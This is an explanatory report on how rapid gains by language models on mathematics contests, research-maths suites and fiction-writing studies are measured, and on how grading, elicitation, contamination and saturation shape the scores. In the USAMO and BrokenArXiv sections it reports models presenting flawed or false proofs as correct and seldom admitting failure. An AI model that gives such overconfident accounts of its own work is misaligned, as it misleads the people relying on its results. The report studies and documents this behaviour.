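# Rapid gains by language models on mathematics, fiction and essay benchmarks: how they are measured and explained

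## What a jump in a benchmark score can mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Between 2021 and 2026, the best scores on several mathematics benchmarks rose from near zero to near 100%, some of them within a year or two. Ratings of models' stories and essays have also risen, though it is harder to say how much the writing improved. A jump is a rise in the best score that is large for the time it took, or larger than people expected from earlier results. A more capable model can cause a jump, and so can a change in how people run or mark the test.

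The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pretraining, the first stage, a developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The model predicts each next token, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections inside it) to make wrong predictions less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. The developer may give it good answers to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In mathematics, the reward can come from a program that checks the final number, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

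After training, a model answers questions, normally without any change to its weights. This step is called inference, and the computation it uses is inference compute. A user can increase inference compute by letting the model write longer working or make several attempts. Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer. According to the same review, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, while earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more training data. Two scores a year apart may therefore reflect differences in what the model learned, in how long it worked on each question, or in both.

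### Three ways to mark an answer

Marking is easiest when a task has one short answer that a program can check. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for high-school students that model developers also use as a test. It has 15 questions, and the Mathematical Association of America, which runs it, requires each answer to be an integer from 0 to 999. A much easier question of the same form is "How many positive integers below 1000 are multiples of 7 but not of 5?" The answer is 114, and the program looks for 114 at the end of the reply. According to the AoPS Wiki's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. Under this exact-match scoring, a sound method with one arithmetic slip gets no credit, while a bad argument that happens to end in 114 gets full credit.

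The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the next contest up, sets six proof problems over two days, and graders read each proof and mark it out of 7. The organisers don't publish a marking scheme, so for *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) wrote their own for the 2025 problems. Problem 1 asks for a proof that every digit of n^k, written in base 2n, exceeds a given number d once the odd number n is large enough. Their scheme gives 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for rewriting the formula so that it is easy to bound, 2 for the bound, and 1 for finishing the argument. A proof that stops at the rewritten formula earns 4 of the 7 points.

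Other schemes are stricter about unfinished work. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes only four marks in its general guidelines: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for substantial progress and 0 for anything less. The stalled proof would probably get 1 out of 7 under these guidelines, or 14%, compared with 57% under the earlier scheme.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out in *LitBench* that stories have no correct answer. The same is true of most of what makes an essay good. Judges can still use a rubric, a list of qualities with a mark for each. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a set of texts that 11 professional evaluators marked from 0 to 3 on creativity, style and emotional resonance, after eight hours of practice with the scale. A story with marks of 2, 3 and 1 would total 6 out of 9.

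The alternative is pairwise comparison, in which a judge reads two texts written to the same instructions and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns many such choices into ratings. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each language model i a strength γᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j at γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). A new model that wins three in four comparisons against an old one is therefore three times as strong, which puts it about 190 points ahead on the usual Elo scale. These ratings have no maximum, and they are relative to the opponents and judges used.

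Fiction benchmarks also differ in who judges the stories. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) covers one that collects votes from users, one that uses a single language model to compare stories, and one that uses several language models to fill in a rubric of about 18 questions. A language model used this way is called a model judge.

### Where the points come from

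In October 2024 a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out with a reported score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The research group Epoch AI ran the same model on the questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. A 10-point gain from one year's model to the next would count as real progress, but Epoch attributed this gap to test settings. It could not say which settings were responsible, because testers often do not publish their prompts.

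*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a score as the joint product of the questions, the prompt, the way the model generates text, the scoring rule, the model itself, and noise. A change in score between two dates comes from one or more of these six.

Greater ability means that the newer model would also do better on fresh tasks of the same kind, under the same conditions. Better elicitation means getting better results from a model without retraining it. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques, including better prompts, access to tools such as a Python interpreter, and picking the best of several replies. Picking from several replies also uses more inference compute, which is worth counting separately because it costs money on every question.

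A limit on computation can hide an ability almost completely. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave one small model 1,319 grade-school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K and changed only the maximum length of its replies. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The difference is mostly due to truncation, since the 8-token limit cut off every reply. Nearly all the replies could finish within 512 tokens, and doubling that limit added only 1.14 points.

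A score can also jump because the training data contained test questions or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. The model may then partly recall answers instead of working them out.

A score may also rise because the test or the grader changed. Verma scored one set of replies using three different rules for extracting the final number from each, and the results ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for the three lower tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. If a model solves every sound question but always loses the point on faulty ones, it scores 57%, and correcting the test would raise its score to 100% with no change in the model.

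The last of the six explanations is chance. One question on a 15-question AIME is worth 6.7 percentage points. Even on the larger GPQA Diamond, one model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80% when Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes those differences as too small to tell from noise.

To see how to separate the six possible meanings of a jump, suppose a model scores 40% on a public mathematics test and a newer model scores 70% a year later. Over that year, the testers also rewrote the prompt, allowed ten times as much working, and replaced the program that extracts the answers. An evaluator who still has the old model can start from the old setup, change one thing at a time, and measure the score after each change.

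| Step | Score | Gain in points | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, single published run | 40% | | |
| Average of many runs | 42% | 2 | Chance |
| New answer-reading program | 46% | 4 | Changed grader |
| New prompt | 49% | 3 | Elicitation |
| Longer working | 52% | 3 | Inference compute |
| New model, on freshly written questions | 64% | 12 | Ability |
| New model, on the public questions | 70% | 6 | Prior exposure |

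The fresh questions have to be as hard as the public ones, so suppose the old model scores 52% on both sets. Greater ability then accounts for 12 of the 30 points. In practice, equal difficulty is hard to guarantee, and any difference would credit some points to ability that came from exposure, or the reverse.

But the evaluator could have brought in the new model before lengthening the working. Here are the four scores this takes, all on fresh questions with the new prompt and grader:

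| | Short working | Long working |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 49% | 52% |
| New model | 54% | 64% |

How much of the 15-point gain is due to each change depends on which is counted first, and neither order is more correct. If the longer working is counted first, it adds 3 points and the new model adds 12. If the new model is counted first, it adds 5 and the longer working adds 10. The results differ because the new model makes much better use of long working than the old one does, so 7 of the points appear only when both changes are in place.

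A common remedy is to average each cause's contribution over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint gain. By this measure, the new model in the example accounts for 8.5 points and the longer working for 6.5. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used this method to divide up a decade of gains in image recognition, and attributed 25% to 71% of them to better algorithms, depending on which two systems were compared. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that 60–95% of the gains in pretraining language models between 2012 and 2023 came from greater computing power and 5–40% from better algorithms.

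Averaging gives one answer per comparison, but it does not make the causes independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for 88% of the efficiency gains it extrapolates, and both yield larger gains as computing power grows. Some of the apparent contribution from algorithms therefore comes from scale.

A full Shapley split of the invented case would also require measuring 32 combinations, because five causes remain once chance is averaged out, and each has an old and a new state. Some combinations require an old model that saw the test questions in training, so it would have to be trained again. Outsiders can rarely do that with a commercial model, so most studies isolate one or two causes and leave the rest mixed together.

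### Three senses of "sudden"

People call a jump sudden for different reasons, most commonly because the score rose a lot in a few months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI.

A score can also jump when it is plotted against model size or training computation instead of date. If small models all score near zero and the score then climbs steeply past a certain size, researchers call the ability emergent. Whether the steep rise comes from the model or the scoring rule is a separate dispute.

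A gain can look abrupt over time but smooth against scale, or the reverse. Suppose a score rises by a steady 10 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. If developers increase computation a thousandfold in two years, the score rises 30 points in that time, which looks abrupt when plotted by date but smooth when plotted against computation. Conversely, a steep climb between two model sizes will look gradual by date if developers take five years to get from one size to the other.

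A gain can also be sudden relative to forecasts, meaning that the score beat what people had predicted. This depends on the forecasters as much as on the models. Someone who expected gains of 5 points a year will be shocked by a steady 15, while a steep jump may not surprise someone who had seen unpublished results.

### Saturation

Scores can also level off while models keep improving. If a model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly, its successor can gain at most three points, even if it can solve much harder problems, because the test contains none. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Faulty questions lower the ceiling further. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, scores that level off at 95% may mean that models already answer every question correctly.

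*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the leading models become impossible to tell apart. For example, if the best model scores 96% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 93%, the gap is 3 points. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions, in this case 20, to keep very large tests from dominating. This makes the uncertainty about 7 points and the index 0.84, well into the "high" band. If the formula used all 400 questions, the uncertainty would be 1.6 points and the index 0.03.

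The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on one modelling choice. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index also does not directly account for how high the scores are, so a benchmark can look saturated when five models are clustered at 20%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a new kind of model may end it.

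When scores cluster near the top of a benchmark, it can mean that models have mastered the task, or only that the test is too small or too easy to show the remaining differences. In either case, researchers usually move on to a harder benchmark, often one they design so that current models fail it. The best score on the new test then starts near zero, leaving almost the whole scale for later gains. This is part of the reason scores can rise so dramatically from near zero to near perfect.

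## Competition mathematics scores, 2021 to 2026

The best scores approached 100% on one mathematics test after another, roughly from the easiest to the hardest. In a July 2025 post, which appears in the forum thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei estimated that a top human needs about 0.1 minutes for a grade-school problem from GSM8K, 1 minute for a problem from the MATH dataset, 10 minutes for one from the AIME and 100 minutes for one from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading world contest for school students.

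### MATH and Steinhardt's forecasts

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published MATH in 2021, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The dataset contains 12,500 problems from American high-school contests and uses exact-match scoring. The best model they tested scored 6.9%. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40% on a sample of the problems, and a three-time IMO gold medallist got 90%.

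In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped create the dataset, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score in each of the next four years. They expected about 13% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by mid-2025. At the end of June 2022, Google announced that Minerva, a model it had trained on a large amount of mathematical text, had scored 50.3%, about three years earlier than the forecasters had expected.

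Part of the 50.3% came from inference compute, because Google let Minerva attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer. With a single attempt per problem, the score was about 34%, still more than twice the forecast, so the extra attempts cannot explain why Minerva beat it. By 2025, Petrov and colleagues described MATH as effectively solved, and researchers had moved on to harder contests.

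### AIME from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI reported results on the 2024 AIME when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. According to the announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised o1's score to 83%. The problems and their solutions had already been online for months, so the scores may partly reflect prior exposure to them.

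MathArena, a project run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, reduces that risk by testing models on new contests. A later version of *MathArena* (2025) reports results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven contests. The leading models, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on these problems than the top 1% of human participants.

A few months later, AIME scores had little room left to rise. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), another high-school contest with short answers. The year's two AIME papers have 30 questions in total, so 97% means missing about one.

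MathArena had tried to keep short-answer contests useful by collecting harder questions. In August 2025 its researchers searched that year's contests for problems that four leading models failed on all four attempts. The resulting set, Apex, had 12 problems, and the four models scored zero on it by design. The best score on Apex has since reached 80%. The best score is 94% on a companion set of 48 problems that at least one of the four models had sometimes solved.

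Choosing problems that models fail also tends to select flawed ones. At a late stage, closer checking showed that half of Apex's 24 candidate problems had faults that made them unsolvable for the best models.

### Written proofs at the USAMO

In March 2025 Petrov and colleagues gave several reasoning models the six proof problems from that year's USAMO within hours of the problems' release, and added newer models over the following months. Each model tried every problem four times. Two of four judges independently marked each problem. All four judges had been on a national IMO team or had reached the final stage of selection for one.

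Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. Of their 168 solutions, only one, by Grok 3 to Problem 1, earned full marks. OpenAI's o1-pro averaged 1.2 points out of 42 despite costing $228 to run. The other four models earned most of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest.

A year later MathArena repeated the exercise with the 2026 problems.

| Contest | Model | Average points out of 42 | Score |
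|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 30% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 25% |
| | o3 | 9.1 | 22% |
| | o4-mini | 8.0 | 19% |
| | Best of the other seven models | 2.0 | 5% |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 41.3 | 98.2% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 40.0 | 95.2% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 74.4% |
| | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 25.5 | 60.7% |
| | Kimi K2.6 | 21.5 | 51.2% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8 | 47.0% |

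The size of the year's gain depends on which 2025 score is used as the baseline. Dekoninck and colleagues use just under 5%, which they call the best score of any model released before the 2025 contest. Petrov and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, list Gemini 2.5 Pro as available before the problems became public, which would make the baseline 25%. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, a few days after the contest. That was too soon for published solutions to have played much part in its training, so 25% is a fair baseline for the end of that month. Its release alone raised the best score by 20 points in under a week.

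The marking also changed. In 2025 people marked every solution, though they knew that some later entries, including those from all four leading models, came from newly added systems. In 2026 a panel of three language models marked the proofs first, and MathArena's researchers then reviewed every solution. For two geometry problems, on which many models wrote pages of algebra, the reviewers mostly checked the faults the panel had already found. A missed error there could have added a few points, but it could not have raised a score from 25% to 95%, because the two problems are worth only a third of the marks.

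Six problems a year are too few to rank closely matched models, and MathArena's researchers use them only to follow the field as a whole. But official juries have also given models high marks for proofs. The organisers of the Putnam competition, a proof contest for undergraduates, agreed to mark six sets of AI solutions in December 2025. The graders used the same rubrics as for the human papers, and knew that AI had written the solutions but not which model had written each set. A DeepSeek model, running in a system that checks and revises its own proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three humans.

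Some models made more progress on final answers than on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 had a nearly perfect score on the 2026 AIME, which grades only final answers, but earned less than half the marks on the 2026 USAMO, which requires proofs.

### How the errors changed

Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO shows what the early models could and could not do. It asks for which positive integers k the quantity

(1/(n+1)) · [C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k]

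is a whole number for every positive integer n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the quantity is (2^k + 2)/3, which is a whole number only when k is even. One line of arithmetic therefore rules out every odd k and suggests the right answer, all even k. The hard part is to prove that every even k works for every n. On an exact-match test, the guess would have earned full credit. With judges reading the proofs, no model averaged more than 0.3 of the 7 points.

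In 2025, the judges found that models asserted without proof that patterns in small cases always held, called crucial steps trivial and skipped them, and often tried the same wrong approach on all four attempts. Flawed logic was the most common reason for a proof to fail. Arithmetic was mostly sound, except in the original DeepSeek-R1. QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy Problem 5 but gave its final answer as 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training methods that reward a single boxed answer.

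The models also almost always presented their solutions as correct, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. Among all the 2025 solutions, the judges noted only two clear acknowledgments of failure, both in o3's answers to Problem 2.

In the 2026 contest, GPT-5.4 lost only about 2 of 42 points, and the judges commented more on the style of the proofs than on their correctness. They found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow. Qwen3.5's were often too short and left out important details, while GLM 5's had long paragraphs that were hard to follow.

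Models continued to claim proofs of false statements after their competition scores had risen. MathArena measures this with its BrokenArXiv benchmark, by asking models to prove plausible statements that recent research papers show to be false. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 74% at the USAMO but scored 13.8% on that month's 56 BrokenArXiv statements, even though a model could get full marks by admitting that it had no proof. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra claimed no proof in any of its 168 responses to a newer set of false statements. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said that it could not prove it in the other 91.

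### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The IMO has six proof problems worth 7 points each, which contestants solve in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 Google's system solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, but took two to three days, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The system was specialised, and people first had to translate the problems for it. A year later Google and OpenAI each announced 35 points. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition, while OpenAI also claims* (2025) describes these as the first AI results above the gold-medal threshold. The software developer Simon Willison found Google's 2025 result much more impressive than its silver, because a single model had worked within the time limit and without translation.

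The marks in the following table come from very different kinds of grader.

| Year | Entrant | Points out of 42 | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google's Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former IMO medallists, outside the official process |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, public version | about 13 | MathArena |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to RedNote |
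| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | Huawei announced the score |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Three language models, with human experts checking one solution per problem |
| 2026 | Four models run by an investor | 42 each | Unofficial run |

In 2025 the IMO worked officially with some AI developers for the first time. The Express Tribune reported that IMO judges certified the results of those companies, including Google. Dawn (2025) quoted a Google statement in which the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score of 35 points and said graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. OpenAI was not part of this arrangement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, three former IMO winners independently marked OpenAI's proofs, and the company said it had used the contest's time limits and allowed no internet, code or other tools.

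Even an official mark covers only the text that the graders read. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* quotes Dolinar telling reporters that the IMO could not validate the methods, including how much computing power the companies used, whether a human had helped and whether anyone could reproduce the result. Some of those who marked the contest objected to the word "official" altogether. In *IMO 2025*, a grader's account of the event, sragavan99 (2025) calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few individual coordinators is different from using a channel that all the officials endorse. Dolinar's confirmation answers part of this objection for Google but not for OpenAI.

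The public could not use either of these systems at the time. *AI for Mathematics* (Gadgil, 2025) recounts that MathArena tested the models it could use and gave the verdict "Not Even Bronze". Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 31%, and the best public models in *MathArena*'s later results still scored below 40%. Google then released a variation of Deep Think, for which it reported 61% on the same problems, compared with 83% for the version that won gold. Much of the difference between the headline results and the independent tests in 2025 therefore arose because the headlines were about unreleased models and the tests used released ones.

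The 2025 gold medals were also less informative than they looked. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both companies' systems solved the same five problems, none of which was harder than problems AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The contest had almost no problems of intermediate difficulty, so somewhat weaker or stronger systems could also have scored 35 points. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* warned that the starting point was already high.

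AI models got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Shanghai in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits the first perfect score by an AI model to RedNote, the Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu. Huawei announced a perfect score for its own model in the same week. Companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and had to submit solutions within a time limit. RedNote said that no human had intervened and that it had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

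The unofficial runs soon matched these scores. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. He reported on LinkedIn that all four scored 42 points, which is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic published a more careful test in its system card for Claude Opus 5. The model wrote four separate solutions to each problem without tools, and three other language models judged all 24 to be correct. Human experts then graded six solutions that Anthropic had selected in advance and gave each 7 out of 7.

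The model got all 24 attempts right, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Leaked solutions are also unlikely, because the model's knowledge ends in May 2026, two months before the contest. The 2026 exam was probably not easy, since the gold-medal threshold, which depends on how the human contestants do, was 29 points, compared with 35 in 2025. However, seven contestants got full marks in 2026, compared with five in 2025, so the hardest problem may have been easier.

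### Which levels of difficulty fell first

A contest score combines results on easy and hard problems. Epoch AI separated them by placing problems from the 2025 AIME, USAMO and IMO on a single difficulty scale. It used contest ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics education company, and ratings that Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, gave to individual olympiad problems. The results below cover models up to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

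| Level | Typical problems | Best results by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | AIME questions 1 to 13 | Several models above 95% at every level |
| 6 | AIME questions 14 and 15 | GPT-5 at 69% |
| 7 | Easier USAMO and IMO problems | Every problem solved at least once, but not reliably |
| 8 | Middling USAMO and IMO problems | Solved by the experimental IMO systems, and by Grok 4 Heavy in a run its developer reported |
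| 9 | Hardest USAMO and IMO problems | None solved |

Models mastered the levels in order of difficulty. At levels 6 and 7, the remaining problem was mostly reliability. GPT-5 solved each of the four level-6 problems in at least one of four attempts, so it could solve all of them, but not every time. On 15 HMMT problems of about the same difficulty, it scored 78% and failed completely on only one. The experimental IMO systems then solved all three level-7 problems at the 2025 IMO in their only attempt, which suggests that better methods could close this gap in reliability.

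Repeated attempts did not help at level 9. Epoch AI gave the public version of Deep Think ten tries at a level-9 problem from the 2024 IMO, and all ten failed. Deep Think also failed all ten tries at a level-8 problem from the same year, although experimental systems had reached that level.

The upper levels contain so few problems that one unusual problem could change the results. Level 8 has four from 2025, and level 9 has two from 2025 and one from 2024. The scale also stops at 2025, but in 2026, within a year of Epoch AI's analysis, models were getting full or nearly full marks on the USAMO and IMO, where an average third or sixth problem belongs to level 9. Models went from no recorded solutions at the top level to routine ones in less time than they took to go from 12% on the AIME to saturating it.

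### From contests to research mathematics

MathArena has retired all its contest benchmarks because of saturation and the risk of contamination. It now uses questions from new research papers and replaces the questions every month or quarter. In ArXivMath, models must give a final answer based on a result in a recent paper. In the August 2026 edition, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem. In BrokenArXiv, models are told to prove false statements, such as that some finite nonabelian group of odd order has a commuting probability of 1/17, meaning that two elements picked at random commute one time in 17. In ArXivLean, models must write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

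Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best score on this suite rose from a little under 20%, for GPT-5, to 80.6%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, in about a year. These figures are partly estimates because MathArena does not run every model on every question. It uses statistics to predict each missing result from the model's other results, including those on the retired contests. When the researchers hid known scores and predicted them, the predictions were off by 5.5 percentage points on average, which is far too little to account for a rise of 60 points.

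The 60 points are harder to interpret because the three benchmarks test different things. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90% to 97% on the last three editions of ArXivMath and 80% to 86% on BrokenArXiv, but only 36% on ArXivLean, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47%. The average counts every question equally, and ArXivLean supplies only 53 of the 373 questions, so GPT-6.1 Sol's low score there has little effect on its average.

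BrokenArXiv now gives two of three points to a model that admits it cannot prove the statement. A program that replied "I cannot do this" to every question in the suite would score about 29% overall, which is more than the estimate for GPT-5. Part of the year's gain therefore came from models that stopped claiming false proofs. This makes them more useful to mathematicians, but it doesn't show that they can solve harder problems. The ArXivMath scores are better evidence of that. Across 28 models, they correlate at 0.95 with scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where human experts wrote the questions.

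First Proof, a test run by a group of mathematicians, comes closer to real research because experts read full written proofs. For its second round, in 2026, the organisers asked mathematicians in many fields for problems and paid specialists to grade the responses. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that they accepted only publicly available models. The four entrants were ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems built by university groups. The best of the four, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, was built around the same ChatGPT model, which could query other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it could not make progress.

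That system solved six or seven of the ten problems, according to a later part of the Scientific American report. Some attempts cost almost $1,000 and still produced a wrong answer, and many of the proofs failed to cite earlier work. The result reflects the combined system and its budget as much as the language model inside it. It is also out of date, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came later.

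In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof with a version checked in Lean, as it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn around in, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

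## Fiction and essay results, 2023 to 2026

Most studies of fiction and essays compare models with human writers at a single date, so evidence on the rate of improvement comes from a few smaller studies that tested older and newer models on the same tasks. Researchers can reuse a 2021 mathematics test and its answer key in 2026, but to repeat a writing test they need the same instructions and preferably the same readers, because readers disagree about quality and their standards may change as they see more AI text.

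### Trained writers as judges

In a 2024 experiment by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, ten creative writers applied 14 pass-or-fail tests of creativity to 48 stories, some by professional authors and the rest by models available in 2023. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the professionals' stories, according to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026).

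Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 writers and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. Nearly all the writers were graduates or students of leading American creative writing programmes. For every author, three of the writers each wrote a passage of 200 to 450 words. Their instructions contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the new passage's intended content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, received the same instructions and wrote one passage each per author.

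The researchers then bought the books of 30 living authors from the list and used them to give one of the models, GPT-4o, extra training, known as fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on each author's work separately, leaving out the passage it would have to imitate. This took, on average, 583 times as much text as the instructions alone.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own passages, and 131 college-educated lay readers. Nobody told them that some passages came from AI. Three writers or five lay readers compared each human passage with an AI passage on the same content, and the majority decided the result. The table gives the share of comparisons that the AI passage won.

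| | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, instructions only | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Writing quality, after fine-tuning | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closeness to the author's style, instructions only | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closeness to the author's style, after fine-tuning | 81.1% | 80.0% |

The first row covers three models and 50 authors, while the second covers only GPT-4o and 30 authors, so it is fairer to compare GPT-4o's results alone. Experts preferred its writing in 12% of cases when it had only the instructions and in 62% after fine-tuning, a gain of 50 percentage points without a new generation of model. If a company had released the two versions a year apart, the experts' votes would have looked like a sudden improvement in AI writing.

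The fine-tuned passages overlapped little with the originals, so GPT-4o was not simply reproducing them. But its task was narrow, because the instructions supplied the characters and events, and the model only had to choose the words, sentences and narrative voice for about a page. Chakrabarty and Dhillon caution that their results do not extend to long texts, and that trained writers may not be especially good at imitating other people. So although experts preferred AI on this task, humans may still be much better at inventing and sustaining a whole story.

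For the same reason, the 2024 and 2026 experiments cannot be combined to show a trend, since they used different tasks and different readers. The 2024 experiment compared complete stories with work by successful professionals, using tests of creativity. The 2026 experiment compared short imitations with work by writers early in their careers, and readers chose between two passages.

Publishing also offers some evidence, but it is even harder to interpret than laboratory results. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 over allegations that AI had written about 78% of it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) mentions that the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI in May 2026. These accusations are not proof, and it is unclear in both cases how much a person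 planned, selected or revised.

### Why lay readers give different results

Chakrabarty and Dhillon's abstract describes lay readers as consistently preferring AI writing, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Before fine-tuning, lay readers chose the AI passage for quality in 84 of 150 comparisons. If each choice were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six. Lay readers slightly preferred the human passages on closeness to the author's style. Their preference for AI became clear only after fine-tuning.

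The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations and paid more attention to the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the choice of details. In one pair, an expert liked the internet slang in a passage because it made the main character believable as a millennial who spent too much time online. A lay reader found the same passage hard to follow and chose the plainer one. Another lay reader complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for writing long sentences.

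Experts did not always judge by their own standards. One writer, after learning that they had preferred AI passages, admitted looking mainly for readability. Judges who read many short extracts out of context may reward smooth prose more than they would in a book.

Experts agreed with each other much more often than lay readers did. On writing quality and style, the agreement statistic ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 for experts and from 0.07 to 0.22 for lay readers, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. This affects the size of the gain a study can detect. Suppose one passage is better and each expert has an 80% chance of picking it. A majority of three experts will pick it 90% of the time. If each lay reader has only a 55% chance, a majority of five will pick it 59% of the time. A result near 50% may mean that two texts are equally good, or that readers want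 different things from them.

After fine-tuning, experts' preference for GPT-4o rose fivefold, but the change in lay readers' preference for it was not statistically significant. Lay readers had already preferred GPT-4o to the other two models before fine-tuning. A benchmark with only lay judges would have missed most of the gain that the experts saw.

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, found a similar split on a much shorter task. They asked 60 people and 60 models to write stories of about five sentences that each included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". They also asked the writers to avoid the obvious story, which for those words would be about posting a letter. Ninety-six lay raters considered the models' stories more creative than the human ones, but two expert raters tended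 to agree with automatic measures that favoured the human stories on novelty and surprise.

Lay raters gave higher ratings to stories with greater linguistic complexity, a measure that included word count, and the models wrote longer stories. The experts responded more to a story's meaning and were better at telling which stories came from AI. But these experts were two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience, so their view carries less weight than that of the 28 trained writers. The human authors were also members of the public, who are much easier to beat than professionals.

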